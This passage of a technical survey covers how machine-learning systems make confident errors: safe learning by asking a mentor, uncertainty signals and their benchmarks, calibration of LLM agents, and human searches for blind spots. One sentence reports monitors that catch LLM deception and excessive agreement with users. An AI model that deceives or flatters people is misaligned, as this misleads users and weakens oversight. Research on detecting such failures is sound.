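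Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as a particular kind of crash. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the probability the agent initially gives to a world that matches the real one until the event occurs and yields no reward afterwards. If *w* is 0.01, setting β to 0.9999 limits the chance to 1%, while a β of 0.95 gives a limit of 5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Designers don't have to define the bad event in advance, but the agent's models must include the true world and the true mentor, and the computation is feasible only when those models are very simple.

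Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, considered the risk at each step instead of reasoning about whole worlds. Each step carries some chance of avoiding an irreparable error, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step therefore has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without such an error. The aim is for the agent's overall chance to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls to zero.

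They first proved that, in general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if it asks its mentor for help on only a vanishing share of steps. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The agent never asks in most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over a long run these risks make catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

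Their positive result assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that is learnable in the usual sense, and that advice transfers between similar inputs. The second assumption means that if the agent responds to input *x* with the mentor's action for input *x*′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′. The agent follows a standard learning method and asks the mentor when the current input is too far from every past input on which it asked and the mentor chose the action the agent now plans. It also asks at random on some steps, even when the input looks familiar.

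Under these assumptions, the gap between agent and mentor and the rate of asking both go to zero, though the rate of asking can fall very slowly. If the inputs have *n* dimensions, the limit on questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million steps is about 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. With ten dimensions, halving that limit as a share of steps would take a run about four trillion times longer. These are upper limits, so an agent might ask much less in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

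*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents that must also earn rewards where some actions are irreversible. Suppose one untried action leads to permanent high reward and another to permanent low reward. No agent can tell which is which without trying one or asking. The paper proved that, with a mentor and the transfer assumption, both the average shortfall against the mentor and the rate of asking go to zero.

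### When waiting is an option

Chow's rule covers one decision at one moment. A car approaching a stopped vehicle can also wait for a better view, which may settle the question or may take the car past the point where anybody can help. This is a stopping problem: at each moment the car either asks or continues for one more step and faces the same choice again. If *V* is the lowest expected cost from the present moment onwards, then

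*V* = min(cost of asking now, *r* × *E* + (1 − *r*) × expected *V* at the next step),

where *r* is the chance of an irreversible error during the step.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stopped vehicle is part of an emergency scene. With the same costs as before and a person who is always right, driving on has an expected cost of 10 and asking now costs 2. If another second will give a clear view, the car can wait and then ask only if there is an emergency. The expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, plus the cost of the risk *r* taken during that second. Waiting is better than asking now if *r* is below about 1.8%.

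This calculation must also include the person's response time. If an answer takes 10 seconds, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres before receiving it, so the car must request help at least that far before the point of no return. Slowing down shortens this distance and makes it safer to wait for more information.

A confident error also makes a system undervalue a second look. A car that puts the chance of an emergency at 0.5% calculates that a clear view would reduce its expected loss from 0.5 to 0.01, so it would accept hardly any delay to get one. If the true chance is 40%, the clear view would reduce the expected loss from 40 to 0.8.

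Long tasks add another difficulty, because good calibration at each step doesn't imply good calibration for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about software agents built on language models, whose stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline in the paper's experiments. If an agent reports 99% confidence at each of 50 steps and is right 99% of the time at each one, its confidence is perfectly calibrated at every step. But the share of runs without errors could be 99%, if the same 1% of runs go wrong at every step, or only 50%, if no run contains more than one error.

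Lin and colleagues argue that a handover should depend on whether intervening now would change the outcome, which they call the intervention advantage. A run that is 90% likely to fail whatever anyone does gains nothing from a handover. If a run has a 5% chance of failure that a person could remove entirely, handing it over lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which is worthwhile if the burden of a handover is equivalent to 2 points.

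### Which assumptions a blind spot breaks

Most of the guarantees fail under aliasing, where different situations produce the same input. If an ambulance and a van produce the same input, the correct action is not a function of the input, so the true rule can't be among a KWIK learner's hypotheses. Li and colleagues' limit on the number of questions still holds, but their accuracy guarantee does not. Once all the remaining hypotheses predict "drive on", the learner stops asking and never receives the answer that would contradict them. Cohen and Hutter's safety result covers only events that can be identified from the agent's own history and action, and here the two histories may be identical. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's action depends only on the agent's input, which is false if the mentor can see the ambulance's flashing lights.

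Learning to defer handles aliasing better, because Mozannar and Sontag let the person have information the system lacks. With enough ambulances in the training examples, the system could learn that people outperform it on large white vehicles in general. It could then defer on all of them, but at the costs used above this would at best break even.

The reverse is true when the car's sensors detect the lights but its training contained no ambulances. Learning to defer then has no examples showing that the person does better. A KWIK learner can still succeed if flashing lights matter in one of its hypotheses, because its hypotheses will give different predictions for the first ambulance and the learner will ask. But a set of hypotheses broad enough to include the lights will probably also include tree shapes and paint colours, and the learner may have to ask about those too.

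The distance test of Plaut, Zhu and Russell has a similar weakness. If the ambulance differs from a familiar van by a distance of 0.01, and driving on reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.5, then *L* must be at least 50. The limit on the gap between agent and mentor grows in proportion to *L*, so the guarantee is weakest where a small visible difference requires a different action. The random questions could catch some of these cases, but only by chance.

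A faulty simulator can lead a system to rule out the true hypothesis before it asks its first question. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* starts with no prior knowledge and learns the right actions from its mentor, whereas a car trained in simulation has already ruled out many hypotheses. If simulated pedestrians always step back from the kerb, that training may have ruled out the hypothesis that real ones sometimes keep walking, and the remaining hypotheses would then agree on the wrong action. Giving simulated answers less weight would keep the true hypothesis under consideration, but the car would have to ask more questions.

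The person may also miss what the system misses. Someone beside the road can see an ambulance's lights, but a remote helper who sees only the car's camera feed may get the same image. If that image contains no trace of the lights, the helper can do no better than the car, and asking adds 2 to the loss without preventing the error.

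## Benchmark tests of automatic warning signals

Every rule for handing a case to a person depends on a number that rises when the system is likely to be wrong. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this number automatically, and benchmarks compare them on cases with known answers. No signal calculated from the system's own input can separate aliased situations, which look identical to the system, so these tests apply only to blind spots that leave some trace in the input.

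### How the signals work

A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If *f*(*k*) is the logit of answer *k*, the probability of that answer is

exp(*f*(*k*)) / sum of exp(*f*(*j*)) over all answers *j*.

The simplest warning signal is the largest of these probabilities, usually called "confidence". A car with a logit of 4 for "drive on" and 0 for "pull over" has a confidence of 0.98. The energy score, a common variant, is minus the logarithm of the sum in the formula.

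An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, split its uncertainty into two parts using entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the answers:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement.

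If two networks each give "drive on" and "pull over" a probability of 50%, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one network is certain of "drive on" and the other of "pull over", the average is again 50% each, but each network's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

Distance signals use a network's features, the numbers its second-to-last layer calculates to summarize the input. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. If *e* is the input's features, *μ* the average features of a class in training, and *Σ* the covariance matrix of the features, the squared distance to that class is (*e* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*e* − *μ*). A difference from the average counts for more in a direction where the training examples vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard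 deviations of 2 and 0.1, a difference of 1 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, and a difference of 1 in the second adds 100.

Density signals come from a generative model, which is trained on inputs without their labels and estimates the probability density *p*(*x*) of any input *x*. Low density suggests an unusual input, but very high density can too. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Some methods therefore flag inputs whose density is far above or below the usual value.

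Language models allow several more signals:

- **Token probability.** The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73.
- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model for a percentage.
- **Semantic entropy.** The model answers the same question several times, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the signal is the entropy of the groups' shares. Ten answers that all mean the same give 0 bits, and five groups of two give 2.3 bits.
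- **Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations whether the answer is right. It needs a collection of labelled right and wrong answers to learn from. Engineers fit similar failure detectors to robots.

These definitions already determine much of what each signal can do about a confident error.

| Signal | Can it warn when the output probability is high? |
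|---|---|
| Largest output probability, token probability | No, by definition |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes, unless all the members share the gap in training |
| Distance in feature space | Yes, if the network learned features that set the input apart |
| Input density | Yes, if the input as a whole looks unusual |
| Stated confidence | Only where it departs from the output probability |
| Semantic entropy | Rarely, because a very probable answer keeps recurring in the samples |
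| Probe | Yes, if the activations contain a trace of the error and the probe learned from similar errors |

### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the output probability of a very common type of network can rise as inputs become less like the training data. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

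The proof multiplies an input by a growing number *α*. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. There, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to *α*, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. With two answers and a gap of 0.5*α*, the confidence is 0.62 at *α* = 1, 0.993 at *α* = 10 and 0.99995 at *α* = 20. This happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two answers have the same linear part within a region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a standard way to calibrate a network, only delays the rise in confidence until *α* is larger.

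The theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel brightness has a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also ran tests. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of those objects, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on random noise. An uninformed guess among ten answers would warrant only 10% confidence. They then scaled up noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, and moved every pixel back into the valid range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of these images.

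They also found a partial remedy in training the network to spread its probability evenly on noise and on the worst cases near it. Average confidence fell to 0.10 on noise and 0.26 on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs of other kinds of object. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding an extra answer to the network prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. Neither remedy is likely to help much with inputs close to the data, such as the ambulance.

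### What an AUROC can hide

Most benchmarks use the AUROC (also called the AUC), which is the chance that a signal correctly ranks a random pair of one right and one wrong answer. Suppose a system gives three right answers with confidences of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, and two wrong ones with 0.55 and 0.80. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and one that tends to rank pairs the wrong way round scores below 0.5.

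Suppose a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Ninety of the wrong answers have lower confidence than every right answer, and the other ten have higher confidence than every right answer. The ten most confident answers are all wrong, yet the AUROC is 0.90, which looks good. Handing over the 90 least confident cases catches 90 errors with no needless handovers. To catch the other ten by confidence, the system would have to hand over all 1,000 cases.

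A warning signal's AUROC also depends on which cases the benchmark pairs. Some benchmarks pair right answers with wrong ones, while others pair familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. The results can differ greatly because a system can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and can also fail on one that looks ordinary.

Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested signals against many sources of failure and found that the plain output probability did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reported that none of the more advanced signals consistently beat it across medical datasets, and that signals better at detecting unfamiliar inputs weren't necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar ones.

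### The wrong-question critique

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the usual methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs because they measure something else. The output probability measures uncertainty about which of the known answers to choose. Feature distance measures whether the input produces unusual features, but training does not encourage a network to learn features that don't help with its task.

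Their experiments support both points. They tested 14 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the thresholds also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images. Output probability did not distinguish images of striped textures from familiar images, and familiar photographs to which several labels applied often got low confidence. To test feature distance, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features that distinguish cats from vehicles don't distinguish cats from dogs.

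A detector may miss the necessary information even when the features contain it. Li, Lu and colleagues compared ordinary detectors with an "oracle" classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The ordinary detectors did worse, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required access to the unfamiliar images. Features chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

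They make separate objections to the other signals:

- **Ensembles.** Disagreement comes from having too little data to settle on one solution, so it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist.
- **Density.** What matters is how much more likely an input is under the unfamiliar distribution than under the familiar one, and *p*(*x*) gives only half of that comparison. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2. An accurate model of the familiar values flags −2 as readily as 2. A badly wrong model centred far below zero ranks the two groups better, because it gives every higher value a lower density.
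- **An extra "anything else" answer.** A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", rejected bottles and cans but failed on hamsters and mice.

The critique explains well why warning signals miss unfamiliar inputs, but a missed input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In one of the language tests, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another treated over 95% of examples from a different collection, SNLI, as familiar. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so many of those confident answers may have been right.

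*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which describes its findings as complementary to the critique, reports that one benchmark mistakenly included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" inputs. The AUROC was 0.326 with this mistake and 0.911 without it, so a low score can result from a faulty test rather than a faulty signal.

### Testing both questions together

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, examined both questions on the same data. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk trained one network to classify two-second recordings as normal or abnormal, using a hospital collection from more than 2,300 people, and trained a generative model on the same recordings without the labels. They then altered the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident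 in a clinic, such as changing the sampling rate, swapping electrodes or applying a different filter.

The output probability hardly detected the alterations. Its AUROC for telling altered recordings from originals was 0.383 when the sampling rate was doubled. Plain density did worse, at 0.143, meaning it tended to score altered recordings as more familiar than originals. The best signal, Signal in the Noise, scored 0.989. It runs the generative model backwards to turn a recording into noise and checks whether the noise has the bell-curve distribution used in training. It was less accurate on subtle changes, scoring 0.754 when only two electrodes had been swapped.

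The results were different for errors on unaltered recordings. The output probability was a good guide over most of its range, while Signal in the Noise was little help except on the most unusual 1%. But at the very top of the probability range, accuracy dropped among the most confident outputs, a failure that a good AUROC can hide.

Combining the signals gave the best results. The system rejected a recording if Signal in the Noise exceeded a threshold set to reject about 1% of familiar recordings, or if the calibrated probability of being right was below 60%.

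| Rejection rule | Originals only: share answered | Originals only: accuracy | Originals and altered copies: share answered | Originals and altered copies: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Output probability | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Signal in the Noise | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Bomatter and Gouk thus confirm the critique of signals taken from a classifier, but their results count against dismissing generative models in general. To provide this protection, the combined rule would hand 56% of the mixed recordings to a person, and about 16% of the answers it accepted were still wrong. The alterations were also artificial and affected whole recordings, unlike an ambulance's lights, which occupy only part of a camera image.

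On photographs, adding a second signal to the output probability helps less when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, counted an accepted case as a failure if the answer was wrong or the image was unfamiliar, and averaged the failure rate over all levels of acceptance. For a network trained on ImageNet, the average failure rate using the output probability alone was 9.8% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones and 24.1% when they were similar. Adding a Mahalanobis score reduced these rates to 7.7% and 22.6%.

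Even those gains are optimistic, because they rely on the best pair of thresholds for the test data, and a second signal can never make the result worse when thresholds are chosen that way. Li, Sha and colleagues also tested a smaller network with thresholds chosen in advance, using a different set of unfamiliar images. The F1 score for accepting correct answers rose from 24.4 with the output probability alone to 26.0 with two signals. With thresholds chosen on the test data, two signals would have scored 31.9. Designers who don't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect have to choose thresholds in advance, as in the test that scored 26.0.

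### Language models and the reward for guessing

Language models can also give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common scoring methods reward this, because a model gets no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses on 100 questions, with a 10% chance of being right on each, would score about 10 points and make about 90 errors. If the test instead deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 75%.

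The argument explains why a model might not flag its own uncertainty. But a confidently worded guess can still have a low token probability or a high semantic entropy, so those signals could catch it. They are much less useful when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Models can be confidently wrong even on questions they have the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples from Llama and Gemma, two families of openly available models, in which the wrong answer had a high probability and a low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of the errors models made despite having the knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. The rest were less certain, so these signals are useful. However, many right answers also came with low certainty, and a threshold strict enough to catch most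 errors would send a lot of those to a person.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that detectors of unusual inputs catch some failures, such as deception and excessive agreement with users, that classifiers trained to spot bad outputs miss.

### Agents that act over many steps

Most of this research scores single answers. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that researchers must move to studying interactive agents, where uncertainty also comes from users and tools and changes during the task.

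Lin and colleagues measured this in runs by four models. At every step, the agent gave its confidence in the current action and its estimate of the chance that the whole task would succeed. Two models answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, with at most six steps per question. The other two did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with at most 50 steps per task. As a deliberately crude baseline, the study used a formula that predicted success only from the number of steps taken so far.

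| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | AUROC of stated chance of success | AUROC of step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | higher than step count | 0.495 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

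The gap is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence. All four models were badly overconfident late in their runs. In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early while failing ones continue towards the limit, but the agents did not lower their estimates accordingly. Averaging over all steps can hide late overconfidence because early underconfidence cancels it out.

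For Gemini, the strongest of the four models, stated confidence ranked runs better than the step count did, though it was less well calibrated than Qwen2.5's on the same questions. Gemini's late gap rests on only 13 observations, and the small difference in AUROC for Qwen2.5 could be due to chance. In ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better for both models tested. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that its higher confidence estimates tended to go with failure, so a monitor that relied on them would do worse than one that ignored them. The ALFWorld results come from fairly small models, and Lin and colleagues did not test a leading model on tasks of that length.

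Recalibrating Llama's stated chances of success to match past outcomes cut the calibration error from 0.65 to less than 0.001. But the adjusted signal had an AUROC of 0.498, about what random guessing would give. In effect, it gave every case the same 11% chance of success, which was right on average but didn't help in choosing which cases to hand to people.

ALFWorld also has a built-in planner that can calculate how far the agent is from its goal, so Lin and colleagues could find the first step that took it further away. In runs with such an error, the error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth for Llama. The average stated confidence in that step was 0.86 for Qwen3.5 and 0.84 for Llama. Llama's figure is roughly its usual confidence, which ran 11 to 13 points below the share of its steps that were right, about 96%. In about 60% of these runs the agent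 got back to where it had been before the error, but this used up steps, and no more than 10% of the runs went on to succeed.

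## Experiments in which people search for a classifier's confident errors

Automatic warning signals miss many confident errors, so researchers have also asked people to look for these errors. People check cases from a collection or make up new ones, and their answers show where a classifier is confident but wrong. Nearly all of this work concerns single decisions about texts or photographs, which are simpler to audit than an agent that acts over time.

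### Paying people to beat a classifier

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) begins with a firm that uses a classifier to keep its clients' adverts off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a person who checks pages at random will read about 20,000 before finding a hateful one that the classifier labelled harmless. Checking the pages with the lowest confidence is quicker, but the errors it finds are known unknowns rather than confident errors.

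Attenberg and colleagues instead recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five pages, plus a bonus for each error. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents when confidence was close to 100%. Other people trusted by the researchers judged what each page contained.

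The design took several attempts. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the system showed the classifier's answer immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged, because those were easier to find than hateful pages it missed. Some submitted random pages and disputed correct answers. Attenberg and colleagues then set a separate task for each kind of error, which let them quickly reject submissions of the wrong kind.

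The hate-speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted in the final version. An ordinary check, which sampled equally from every level of confidence, found errors in 9% of pages. For a classifier that looked for adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless, whereas in most errors from the ordinary check it was close to the right answer.

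These percentages can't be used to compare effort, because workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding what to submit. The 27% excludes pages they looked at but didn't submit.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors followed patterns. Using only the pages that workers had found, they trained a new classifier to separate offensive pages that the original had passed from harmless pages that it had flagged. The new classifier did well on workers' finds that it had not trained on, so the errors were not all isolated oddities. It did badly on errors from the ordinary check, which suggests that the two searches found different kinds of errors. Some of the pattern may come from the workers, because earning 50 cents for one page gave them a good reason to look for similar ones.

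### Spending labels where errors turn up

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave people a simpler job. A program chooses cases from an existing collection, and a person only has to supply the correct label. The method has four steps:

1. The designers choose a label that is costly to get wrong, such as "cat", and keep only the cases that the classifier gives this label with a confidence above 0.65.
2. A program sorts these cases into groups with short descriptions. It favours groups whose members resemble each other in both features and confidence and differ from the members of other groups.
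3. The program draws one case at random from each group and asks the oracle for the correct label.
4. It then calculates a score for each group, draws another case from the group with the highest score, and repeats this until it has used its allowance of labels.

The last two steps treat the groups as a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of coins between trying them all and playing the best one so far. After *t* labels in total, of which *n* came from a given group, that group's score is

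average gain per label + √(2 ln *t* / *n*).

The square-root term gives a bonus to groups the program has hardly tried. As in the first section, the average gain is precision minus the weighted cost of asking, which was 0.2 in the experiment with photographs.

Suppose a classifier confidently labels 200 pictures "cat", and 75 of them show dogs. The program has sorted the pictures into three groups and used 20 labels.

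| Group | Pictures | Labels used | Errors found | Average gain | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, upright ears | 20 | 7 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.44 |
| White, long whiskers | 100 | 3 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| Brown, outdoors | 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.37 |

The program takes the next picture to label from the group of white animals with upright ears. This group has had a lower error rate so far than the brown animals, but the program has tried fewer of its pictures. If the next picture does show a cat, the group's score falls to 1.30 and the program moves to the brown animals. It has already found 13 errors with 20 labels, whereas random checking would find seven or eight on average.

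Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older results less weight, a step the table leaves out. Each label removes a picture from its group, so early results become a poorer guide to the pictures that remain. The researchers multiply each past result by the number of pictures left now, divided by the number left when that result came in. After ten labels in a group of 20, the first result counts for about half.

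They tested the method on four collections:

- 10,000 sentences from film reviews, which the classifier sorted into positive and negative.
- 10,000 sentences that it sorted into subjective and objective.
- 50,000 Amazon reviews, with training on electronics and testing on books.
- 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with training only on black dogs and on cats that were not black.

For the two collections of sentences, Lakkaraju and colleagues created blind spots by removing some kinds of sentence from the training data. The program could get labels for 20% of the confident cases. They measured regret, the shortfall in total gain compared with always choosing the group with the best expected gain.

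Their complete method had less regret than choosing cases at random, by lowest confidence, or by least similarity to the training data. When they compared bandit rules on the same groups, theirs was best on three collections, and a standard rule was slightly better on the Amazon reviews. With the photographs, the method seldom returned to a group of white cats, which the classifier had been trained to recognize, but kept sampling white chihuahuas until none were left.

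The method depends on errors clustering, and they did cluster in these tests. Lakkaraju and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the errors were spread over the groups, and got values 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. But in three of the four collections, they had created the blind spot by removing a recognizable kind of case. The confidence threshold of 0.65 was also low, since random guessing between two answers is right half the time. Several later studies used the same threshold.

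The search could miss a rare blind spot inside a large group. Suppose the program puts 1,000 large white vehicles in one group, and 20 of them are ambulances. The average gain per label is 0.02 − 0.2 = −0.18, so the program will soon favour other groups. It could do better if a recorded feature, such as a flashing light, let it put the ambulances in their own group. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that such features exist and note that no method could beat blind search without them.

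### Counting errors or covering them

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that scoring a search by the number of errors it finds rewards finding the same failure repeatedly. The tenth picture of one kind of misclassified cat counts as much as the first picture of a new kind. The score also doesn't reflect how well the errors show the extent of a blind spot, and an error on an unusual input counts as much as an error on one that resembles many others.

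The objection had a practical basis. Bansal and Weld trained a classifier on photographs that included no black cats, then looked at the first five errors found by the best possible bandit strategy. Most were striped tabbies near what looked like a cage. The search kept finding examples of the same weakness, which was real but was not the one the researchers had created by leaving out black cats.

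They proposed a measure that gives credit for the part of the collection that the discovered errors help to explain:

coverage = sum over all cases *x* of confidence(*x*) × similarity of *x* to the nearest discovered error.

Suppose a collection has six pictures in one region and four in another, all with a confidence of 0.9, and similarity is 1 within a region and 0 between regions. One error from the larger region gives a coverage of 5.4. A second error from the same region adds nothing, while one from the other region adds 3.6. Counting errors would give a score of 2 whether the second error came from the same region or the other one.

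Finding the set of errors with the best coverage is computationally intractable, even for someone who knows where all the errors are. But coverage has diminishing returns, so a greedy search with this knowledge is guaranteed to get within a constant factor of the best result. Bansal and Weld used such a search as their upper bound. Their practical method works without this knowledge. It multiplies each case's estimated chance of being an error by the coverage the error would add, and queries the case with the highest product. After each label, it updates the estimates for a whole group of cases.

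On their own versions of the four collections, this method achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit and averaged 60.9% of the upper bound. The comparison favours their method, since Lakkaraju and colleagues did not design the bandit to maximize coverage. The bandit achieved less coverage than even choosing the least confident cases.

Coverage suits someone who wants a list of a classifier's different weaknesses, but it depends heavily on how the program measures similarity. Bansal and Weld compared the photographs by their raw pixels. Two photographs of white dogs in different poses can have very different pixels, so the search could count one blind spot as several.

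### Contradicting a rule

A search through a fixed collection can find only errors that the collection contains. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combined such a search with the approach of Attenberg and colleagues, who had paid people to come up with their own examples. Their program first learns short rules that approximate when the classifier makes confident predictions. One rule might be that the classifier confidently labels a film review "positive" if it contains "best" but not "bad".

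A worker then sees a review that fits the rule and that the classifier has confidently labelled positive. If the review is really negative, the worker reports it as an error. Otherwise, the worker tries to edit it so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule, for example "The best part was leaving the cinema". If no such edit seems possible, the worker rejects the task. A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next, based on how often each has led to errors.

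Vandenhof and Law tested the method with Mechanical Turk workers on collections of film reviews, food reviews and text messages. They scored performance as the number of errors found minus a fixed penalty for each action. Their method scored higher than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues by 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5%, in that order. Workers' edits and errors already in the collections both contributed substantially. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with a bandit, so the gains probably came from the workers and the rules. Showing workers the rules helped greatly on the food reviews and text messages but not on the film reviews, where the rules summarized the classifier with a precision of only 60.7%.

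An invented case that the classifier gets wrong proves that it can fail, but doesn't show how often it will fail in use. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) point out in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* that inventing cases is also much harder with pictures than with sentences. It would be harder still for a self-driving car, since a tester would have to stage or simulate each scene.

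### Letting models propose the groups

Recent work uses other AI models to suggest possible error slices, which are groups of cases with an unusually high error rate. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) looks for attributes, such as the angle of a medical scan, where cases with the attribute have a much higher error rate than cases of the same class without it. The classifier receives only the image, but the audit also uses written reports and patient data, so an audit of this kind could expose aliasing. However, the classifier need not be highly confident in the errors in a slice.

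*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that locate objects in photographs. A language model proposes conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on descriptions of the photographs. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits each condition. The program keeps a condition if errors are more common among objects that fit it better.

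To test this, three computer-vision researchers at Apple examined the errors of five existing systems and defined 42 conditions. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these conditions. In object detection, the new method's precision among its ten highest-ranked results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method.

The test does not show whether the method can find failures that experts have overlooked. Zhang and colleagues replaced the systems' output with the correct answer wherever an error fell outside the 42 conditions, so the test contained no other errors to find. The approach could still help with the ambulance problem, because a language model can suggest far more conditions than an engineer is likely to list. But somebody must first collect and label pictures that include ambulances.

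In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that a separate language model's explanation of a group of errors may have little to do with why the classifier failed. They work with classifiers that first predict concepts people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derive the answer from those concepts. Their program changes one predicted concept at a time to see which ones most affect the answer, then groups the errors by the values of those concepts. This bases the explanation on the classifier's own calculation, but it limits the search to concepts the designers included and requires errors that somebody has already labelled.

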